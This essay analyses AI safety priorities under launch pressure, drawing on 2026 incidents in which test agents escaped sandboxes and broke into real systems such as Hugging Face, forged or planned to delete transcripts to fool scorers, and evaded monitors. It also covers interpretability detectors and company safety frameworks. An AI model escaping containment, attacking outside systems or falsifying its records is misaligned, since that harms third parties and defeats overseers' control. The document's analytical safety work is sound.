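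A stronger test would be to run a full evaluation after a rushed release. The developer would keep the model's weights and the findings of the short test, give a separate team three more months with the same model, and publish what the short test missed. More testing will almost always find more faults, so a longer list would not prove much. The developer should therefore write down before the release which findings would stop it, then check whether the longer test produces any of them. It should do the same for some releases that were not rushed, to learn whether their tests were long enough.

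Two teams working separately can also estimate how many faults both have missed, without waiting three months. Suppose one team finds 12 serious faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so a reasonable guess is that its 10 faults are half of the total, which would be 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about four. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams notice the same easy faults, which is likely, so a company should treat four as a minimum.

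METR plans to search for missed failures in OpenAI's largest training run, which is close to the repeated evaluation. To show whether shorter testing misses dangers, METR would also have to record how long it took to find each failure.

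## Does the danger start before release?

The dispute over how long to test a model is mostly about what will happen after its public release. If a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training or testing it, much of the work in the last weeks before launch comes too late. Testing the public filters with attacks and releasing the model in stages do nothing about a model that escaped from a test two months earlier. Containment, monitoring and early alignment evaluations might have stopped it, but only if they were working before the test began. In that case, these measures would rank above anything a company does just before launch.

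### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure their full ability, the company ran them without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking.

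According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 July agents running on these models began to get past the controls that kept them off the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, eleven days after the agents first got out. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

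The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) added in an update that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. OpenAI thought all the evidence suggested that the models were fixated on solving the test.

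Agents had been leaving one another messages through a shared internal system since May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared system. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents escaped again the next day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early warnings. A longer stop in early July would have delayed some test results, but the short one was followed by weeks of paused research.

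Better monitoring might have prevented this, but a longer evaluation before launch could not have, because the harm happened during an evaluation and the model mainly responsible had not been launched. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its customer filters would have flagged the activity as unsafe. In early experiments, the standard instructions and software of its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 per cent.

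OpenAI made those reconstructions itself, when it already knew what to look for. Three outsiders spent six days at the company and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But they looked mainly at the week of the break-in, and Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three, notes that the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Their findings therefore can't confirm that the new monitoring would have caught the agents in time.

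### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model put a harmful software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

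Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who watched 1,000 such runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing a break-in. The rate was probably much higher among runs where the connection was open, but a company that believes its test is sealed has no reason to look at those runs separately. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them in July, and the two victims it had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

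The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target, and Anthropic released the finished model the following month without knowing this. In its March review, METR had suspected that other misbehaviours remained undetected. It was right, although the January model was not the released version. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

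Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and reckless in pursuing their task. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the harmful package. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

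These findings make early alignment evaluations look less dependable than the argument for them assumes, because running a test earlier helps only if someone has already thought of it. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether the setting was real and no permitted solution. It has now added one, and in a simulated version Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

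Anthropic's results for monitoring were mostly more encouraging. Monitors that block an action before it happens caught this behaviour reliably, and the filters on the public Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents Anthropic studied closely. But a new monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to classify everything as simulated. A company that can run only one kind of monitor during its hacking tests would do better to choose one that can block actions.

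### When the test is the hazard

From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The danger in these evaluations came from what the model could do if it got out. But an invented company inside a test has no secrets to steal, so anyone ranking systems by what they contain would understandably put it near the bottom.

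Government testers had similar trouble. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a hacking test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. It detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

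A hacking test is most informative when the model's safeguards are off, which is also when a containment failure would do the most harm. This complicates the case for making tests the last thing to cut. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to let the model try to escape under close supervision, and to check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. These checks take days that a team close to launch may not have. Such a team would be safer assuming its model is a dangerous hacker and protecting it accordingly than running the test in an unchecked environment.

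### What OpenAI moved first

OpenAI made its repairs on the assumption that some part of its defences would fail again. It now puts two separate sets of network controls around risky code written by a model, so that breaching one should not be enough to reach the internet. It is also building tools to stop whole classes of tests quickly. Its strictest standard covers Astra and all work related to hacking. OpenAI plans alignment evaluations throughout a model's life, even for models it uses only internally or only to train other models.

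OpenAI was short of engineers' time, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments before the training that makes models stronger. This is a documented case of triage in which a company put understanding the model ahead of improving it. Both kinds of work had to follow the new containment rules. OpenAI had good reason not to exempt safety work, since the break-in had happened during a safety test.

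Most proposed rankings are for imaginary companies, so one that a real company followed deserves some weight. But OpenAI was ranking kinds of research, so its choice doesn't show whether it would drop red-teaming before monitoring. It also made that choice a few weeks after a public embarrassment, and a company that hasn't had one may be less patient.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models. Axios noted that every major AI developer had by then reported similar incidents.

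### Models that stay inside

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, argued that the problem went beyond a few badly sealed tests. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported on 2 October that they had warned journalists about models that companies run internally without the safeguards used for the public. Chan said such models have not necessarily been through much safety testing either. He thought this was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but named none. He also said the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use their models.

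The two developers' statements support part of this. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models had also run without the public filters. Both companies did this to measure what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to ordinary internal work, where a company could usually keep the public filters on with little extra effort because it has already built them.

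The best independent evidence about ordinary internal work comes from before the summer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

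METR was relatively calm partly because of monitoring. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions, though the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. A model would have had to plan them in its chain of thought, where monitors would have caught it almost immediately. This protection will weaken if models learn to plan without writing their plans down.

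METR acknowledged weaknesses in its exercise. Any company could have withdrawn silently, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It still considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for this kind of danger than tests tied to each public release. Shortening an assessment held on a fixed date also wouldn't bring a launch forward.

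By November, some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop releasing the strongest models. Mills (2026), in a second *Scoop* for Axios, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. These sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some proposed keeping them for internal use, and others wanted training to stop.

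OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how bad the failures of control were. But if companies do keep their strongest models internal, staged release and public filters will no longer protect anyone from those models, and any protection will have to come from safeguards that work during training and internal use.

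### Why release may still be the greater danger

A model reaches far more people who want to misuse it once it is released. Outsiders with access to Claude carried out the operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which range from fraud and surveillance to influence campaigns and biological misuse. A developer's employees are few, and the company knows them and can supervise or dismiss them.

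If one person in a million would use a model to cause a catastrophe, a company with 5,000 employees has about a 0.5 per cent chance of employing such a person, while a group of a million random users has a 63 per cent chance of including one. Screening and supervision should lower the company's risk further. So for deliberate misuse, the weeks before a public launch are still the right time to worry, and a company that cuts the red-teaming of its filters to improve containment may lose more safety than it gains.

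The comparison assumes the company knows who its insiders are. Counting Anthropic's roughly 50,000 contractors, who used its models without the filters against biological weapons, would raise the 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms before April 2026.

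Counting people also misses harm that a model does by itself. AI companies employ few people, but their models do an enormous amount of work, judging by Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. People may also not notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI took only two days to see that its flattering update to GPT-4o was a mistake, because millions of people were using it. But it took eleven days to notice the agents that escaped in July, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

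So far, such failures have caused little harm, whereas fraud and hacking by people already have victims every day. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but it is hard to judge from that number how serious they were. The agents behind the worst known cases were trying to finish a test. METR found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, but knew of none that had taken drastic action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

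### Which harms belong to which stage

| Stage | Harms that can begin there | Safeguards that must already work |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A model breaks out and attacks other systems; a thief copies the weights | Containment, monitoring, security, early alignment evaluations |
| Internal deployment | A model sabotages code or research, or runs copies of itself without permission; an employee or contractor misuses it | All of the above, plus filters and logs for staff and contractors |
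| External release | Criminals use the model for fraud, hacking or weapons; faulty advice reaches millions of people | All of the above, plus capability evaluations, red-teamed filters, staged release and the ability to withdraw the model |

The severity of a danger can also change the stage at which it starts. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, but for a model at the Critical level it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Astra may have reached the Critical level in hacking by August 2026, so OpenAI's own rule already puts the deadline for safeguards against hacking well before any launch. For biological misuse of a model at the High level, most of the work can still wait until people outside the company are about to get access.

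Evidence expected over the next few months could change this division. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of internal agents in late 2026. If it finds that the agents could now keep a rogue deployment going while the company tried to shut it down, internal use would be the most dangerous stage even if every employee were honest. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an eight-week agreement that can be extended.

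The most useful evidence would be whether serious incidents continue once companies seal their tests and leave safeguards on elsewhere. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all happened with safeguards reduced. If such cases stop, the summer's trouble was mainly a fault in how companies ran dangerous tests, and protection against public misuse should get more of the time left before a launch. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox during ordinary internal use, which is a reason to doubt that they will stop. Developers could let outsiders judge by publishing, for each serious incident, which safeguards were on and how long it took anyone to notice.

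## Can interpretability wait?

People who rank safeguards usually name interpretability as the first to postpone. The work is slow, few people can do it, and developers have seldom, if ever, made a release decision mainly because of what they saw inside a model. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Hobbhahn put basic interpretability research in his second layer because he thought it too risky to rely on when time is short.

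But Hobbhahn put simple probes, which also read a model's internal activity, in his first layer. "Interpretability" covers at least three kinds of work that take very different amounts of time. Long-term research aims to explain how models work in general, and may take years to produce anything a release team can use. An audit applies existing tools to one model in the weeks before its release. A detector checks for one kind of behaviour whenever the model runs. Before agreeing to "cut interpretability", a manager should find out which of these the company would lose.

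### How a detector works

A model represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers, which change as they pass through its layers. To build a detector, engineers collect examples of the model doing something bad, such as cheating on a task, and similar examples in which it behaves well. They record the numbers from one layer in both cases. A simple program then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is usually high when the model is cheating and low when it is not. While the model works, the detector calculates

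score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the internal values and the w's are the weights, and it raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. With three values of 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, weights of 2, 1 and 1, and a threshold of 2.5, the score is 2.9 and the detector raises an alert. A real detector uses thousands of values.

Running a detector takes very little computing power, because the model already has to calculate the values that the detector reads. A detector that reads 10,000 values needs about 20,000 extra operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 200 billion operations, so a thousand such detectors would add about 0.01 per cent. OpenAI's much larger overhead is for its whole monitoring system.

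Staff time is the larger cost, and some of the work must be repeated for each model. A new model may arrange its internal values differently, so the old weights may not work on it. If a company has saved its examples, it can run them through the new model and fit new weights fairly quickly. Without saved examples, it must start again just before a launch.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The company built detectors that catch reward hacking in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but reward hacking is a sensible target because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test.

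That break-in also shows why a company might want a detector as well as a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The blogger Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's investigators had to work mostly from what the agents had written. The agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and they had researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found successful forgeries, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

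Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's report on the incident mentions interpretability, according to Henry. METR could not question the research model that was mainly responsible, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody can examine the internal activity of a model that is no longer available. A company with no time to study a model involved in a serious incident could still take the precaution of keeping the model's weights under strict security, which would require few resources.

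### What audits have found since Claude Sonnet 4.5

Audits of internal activity became more useful when models began to detect that they were being tested. In September 2025, evaluators at Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at this than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It generally behaved unusually well when it detected a test, so its good scores might have meant that it was well aligned, or only that it had detected the tests.

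Tests of outputs had revealed the model's awareness of being tested, because the model often mentioned it, but they could not show how much of its good behaviour depended on that awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* devotes 26 pages to internal investigations, including an experiment on this question. Researchers found the patterns of activity that represented being in a test, suppressed them, and reran the alignment scenarios, including honeypots, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. The model misbehaved somewhat more. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

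This work answered a practical question about one model before its release, and nobody had to understand the whole model first. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the work had influenced his thinking.

Anthropic had more trouble with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released soon afterwards. In the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, the model said it recognised the test so often that Anthropic chose not to report full results. The company also expected that the model had recognised the test in many other cases without saying so. A tester who reads only outputs cannot check this directly.

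By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic had a tool that could describe a model's internal values in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how it works. One copy of the model learns to turn a list of internal values into a written description, and another copy learns to turn the description back into the values. The researchers reward the pair when the rebuilt values are close to the originals. Vague descriptions make the values harder to rebuild, so the descriptions become more informative during training.

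In the audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which reading the outputs would have missed. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the tool did better than those without. Some succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

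For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, which separates internal activity into many components that people can often label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the analysis, lists components for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic then estimated which components had influenced the model's actions. If a model deletes a file it shouldn't, this kind of evidence can help distinguish a mistake from an attempt to hide something when the two look the same from outside.

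### How much the findings counted

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes figures on the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

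cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of all transcripts, and never in the 43 per cent where awareness influenced it. If it would otherwise have behaved the same way everywhere, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.8 per cent. If it would have misbehaved in every one of the situations it recognised, the true rate is 44 per cent. The published figure fits both cases.

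It is not even certain whether models behave better or worse when they believe they are being tested. That belief made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, but Anthropic's models attacked real organizations in 2026 partly because they thought the targets were simulated. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on Mythos 5.2 and publishing the result would have answered much of the complaint.

Anthropic released the models after all these audits. The company mostly learned from the findings how far it could trust its other tests, and the findings did not decide the releases. The clearest recent change in its judgement came from incidents in its hacking tests rather than from these audits. Those incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

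Outsiders also can't easily tell how much weight any single finding received. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each risk and then decides by overall impression. He thought this usually led to good decisions, and he tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. But if nobody has said in advance which internal finding would stop a launch, a manager in a hurry can easily argue that the audit makes no difference.

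### Doubts about its reliability

An audit is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Researchers who find a pattern that seems to represent deception can suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. If they find nothing, the model may be honest, or their tools may have missed the pattern. A clean audit is therefore a poor reason to shorten other tests. Nanda also doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks interpretability is useful enough for earlier systems to justify the investment.

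The tools can mislead as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool to write descriptions from which the values could be rebuilt, but did not directly train it to make them true or readable, so a description might include a plausible detail that the model never represented. The team checked its findings on Opus 4.6 with independent methods, but such checks are easy to skip when a launch is close.

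In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out in full how a model computes its answers, because of doubts about that project. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment. They also wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex settings and reason at length. The Hugging Face break-in happened under those conditions, so an interpretability team at OpenAI might not have been able to explain it even with access to the model.

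Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Two of the teams that know long-term research best have moved effort away from it, which partly supports postponing it. But Lindsey's reasons also support doing more interpretability now. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down, and Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also increasingly need to know why a model attacked a real system or tried to cover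 up a forbidden action. And alignment training often works only in narrow contexts, so Lindsey's team wants to predict what a given kind of training will do.

### Which of the three can wait

A working detector should stay on. Removing it saves almost no computing power, and the company may need it most during training and internal use, before anyone has set a launch date. The company should refit the detector to a new model at the start of that model's training. A detector for a new kind of behaviour can wait if nobody has examples to train it on, but another kind of monitor has to watch for that behaviour in the meantime.

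An interpretability audit can sometimes wait a few weeks, depending on how far the company can trust its other alignment tests. If the model rarely seems to recognise tests, the company could release it to a small, closely watched group and finish the audit before a wider release. If the model recognises tests in about 43 per cent of transcripts, the company needs the audit before it relies on the scores, which may mean before wide internal use. A team with time for only one experiment would probably learn most by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and rerunning the most important scenarios. If the model has already failed those scenarios, the launch should stop anyway, and the audit can help find the cause during the delay.

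Two lost weeks hardly matter to a research project that takes years, so interpretability can wait for one launch, but not for every launch. Suppose a company releases a model every eight weeks and moves its interpretability researchers onto launch work for the last two. If they then need another week to get back into their own work, they lose three weeks in every eight, or almost 40 per cent of the year. The loss is easy to overlook because each launch causes only a small part of it.

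The harm from cutting interpretability work comes at later deadlines. Work that takes 6 to 18 months and starts in December 2026 will be ready between June 2027 and June 2028. If the company cancels it now, a release team in 2028 may have a model that writes down little of its reasoning and only tools from 2026 to examine it with. As with security, that team can't make up the missing years of work in the last month.

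Some people hope that AI will soon do this research and fit decades of work into months. Interpretability may be well suited to automation, since it needs less hardware than many other kinds of AI research. This prospect weakens the objection that long-term research will come too late to be useful, but it also tempts companies to leave the work to future models. They would then have to trust those models' research on detecting deception before they had good tools for checking whether the models were deceptive. Human researchers need to have made enough progress by then to check at least some of the results.

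In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but people can change the order in which they build things. His company, Anthropic, now has an opportunity to do so. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). While the pause lasts, no public launch date limits the time for a thorough audit.

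## Do published commitments and laws hold under pressure?

Anthropic paused its general releases in November 2026, nine months after revising its safety policy to remove its main promise to pause. Companies can evidently pause without a rule requiring it, but such a rule matters most when the people in charge would rather continue.

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. According to METR, many of these policies include a promise to halt development if safeguards are not ready. To judge whether such a promise will hold, we need to distinguish duties to act, such as running a test, from duties to publish, such as reporting the result. A company that skips outside testing can still fulfil a duty to publish by truthfully reporting that no outside testing took place.

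### OpenAI's rules for dangerous models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and no later version appears to be public. It covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Every model it covers must go through automated tests before release, and a model with High ability must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

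An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred the release of any model still rated above medium risk, as Goldman and Kahn noted. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. Whether safeguards are sufficient is now a matter of judgement, so a company in a hurry can meet the standard by deciding that it has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, approved of the proposed safeguards against misuse but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

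The slower tests have less protection. OpenAI promises to work with outside testers "when available and feasible" if its Safety Advisory Group asks for expert studies. A tight deadline can release the company from that promise, because a three-week laboratory study isn't feasible when the launch is two weeks away.

Some of the wording is also ambiguous. If a model has High hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But its explanation of this danger refers to models that can also act alone for long periods, so staff could reasonably disagree about whether the requirement covers a model that is good at hacking but can't act alone for long.

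The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The chief executive or the appointee also decides how many people work on the framework, with no minimum. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Even if the newspaper was right, disbanding the team would not by itself have broken the framework, which requires certain work but not a particular team to do it.

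### How the Critical rule worked for Astra

OpenAI's toughest rule applies to Critical models. Until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level, it must "halt further development". It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Astra was a test of both statements. From early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, but it paused only some of its work on the model, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run it had put on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

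OpenAI therefore made the formal finding only when it already had safeguards it considered sufficient. It deserves credit for acting weeks earlier, on suspicion. But a less careful company could avoid a halt by continuing development while it called the question undecided. A duty that starts when a company can no longer rule out the danger would close this gap.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As far as is known, it did not publish a revised version before the release. So when OpenAI judged its first Critical model, outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the decision against.

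OpenAI did publish evidence. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its public safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

Other results were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra made more unauthorized attacks in its simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. A standard written in advance could have settled how much loss of monitoring OpenAI would accept in return for better behaviour.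 OpenAI had no such standard, so it weighed the results itself when the model was ready to launch.

The framework still had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. But the Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the company only weeks earlier, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the framework.

Many of OpenAI's newer rules are outside its framework. OpenAI introduced the requirement to monitor training runs in an August post, and senior leaders' power to veto them in September guidelines that it expects to revise. These rules are stricter than the old framework, but OpenAI could relax them more quietly than it could a formal policy.

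### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements because of a competitor. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements if it

- finds that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
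- remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

A rival's model rarely makes a filter useless. The argument for removing a filter is that it prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, while it still blocks legitimate work. But suppose 100 people want help with an attack and 60 of them could get it from the rival. If OpenAI removed its filter, the other 40 could get help too. Some of the 60 might also fail with the rival's model and succeed with OpenAI's, or lose access to the rival's help when it repaired its filters.

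The condition about remaining more protective prevents two companies from using such clauses to keep undercutting each other, since they can't each be more careful than the other. However, if OpenAI's protection rated 90 on some scale and a rival released a model at 40, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. The least careful strong competitor could then set the level for everyone with a similar clause, unless the condition about overall risk stopped them.

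OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Confirming what safeguards a rival has takes time, so the clause would be hard to use as an excuse in the last week before a launch. It is more likely to matter over several months, if a rival's model with weaker safeguards becomes popular and OpenAI's managers start asking why they are still paying for stricter ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

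Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. A team under pressure could have applied a fairly simple test of whether the required safeguards were ready.

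Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed that commitment. The company separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It replaced much of the old system with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still commits to delaying a dangerous model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

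The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also thought that no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements, such as security against leading state hackers. A promise that a company can't keep does little good, and the company may be tempted to redefine the requirement when it takes effect. Critics suspected Anthropic of this in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard about a week before first relying on it.

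Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but only where it wouldn't interfere much with its business plans. They also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't.

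Anthropic's later conduct partly contradicts that prediction. It paused its riskier training for several weeks during the summer, and pausing general releases in November presumably did interfere with its business plans. But Anthropic itself decides when to pause and when to resume. In August, it argued that its most capable models required no pause, based on the safeguards described in a 186-page report. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have checked what Anthropic had in place against a list of requirements. Now they have to assess a long argument about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

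The policy also changes much more often now. Anthropic issued four versions in the first 29 months, and its version history and the July update together show five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision can mean a company is learning, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises applied to a particular model.

### Google DeepMind's reviews

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, Google reviews a safety case before external release.

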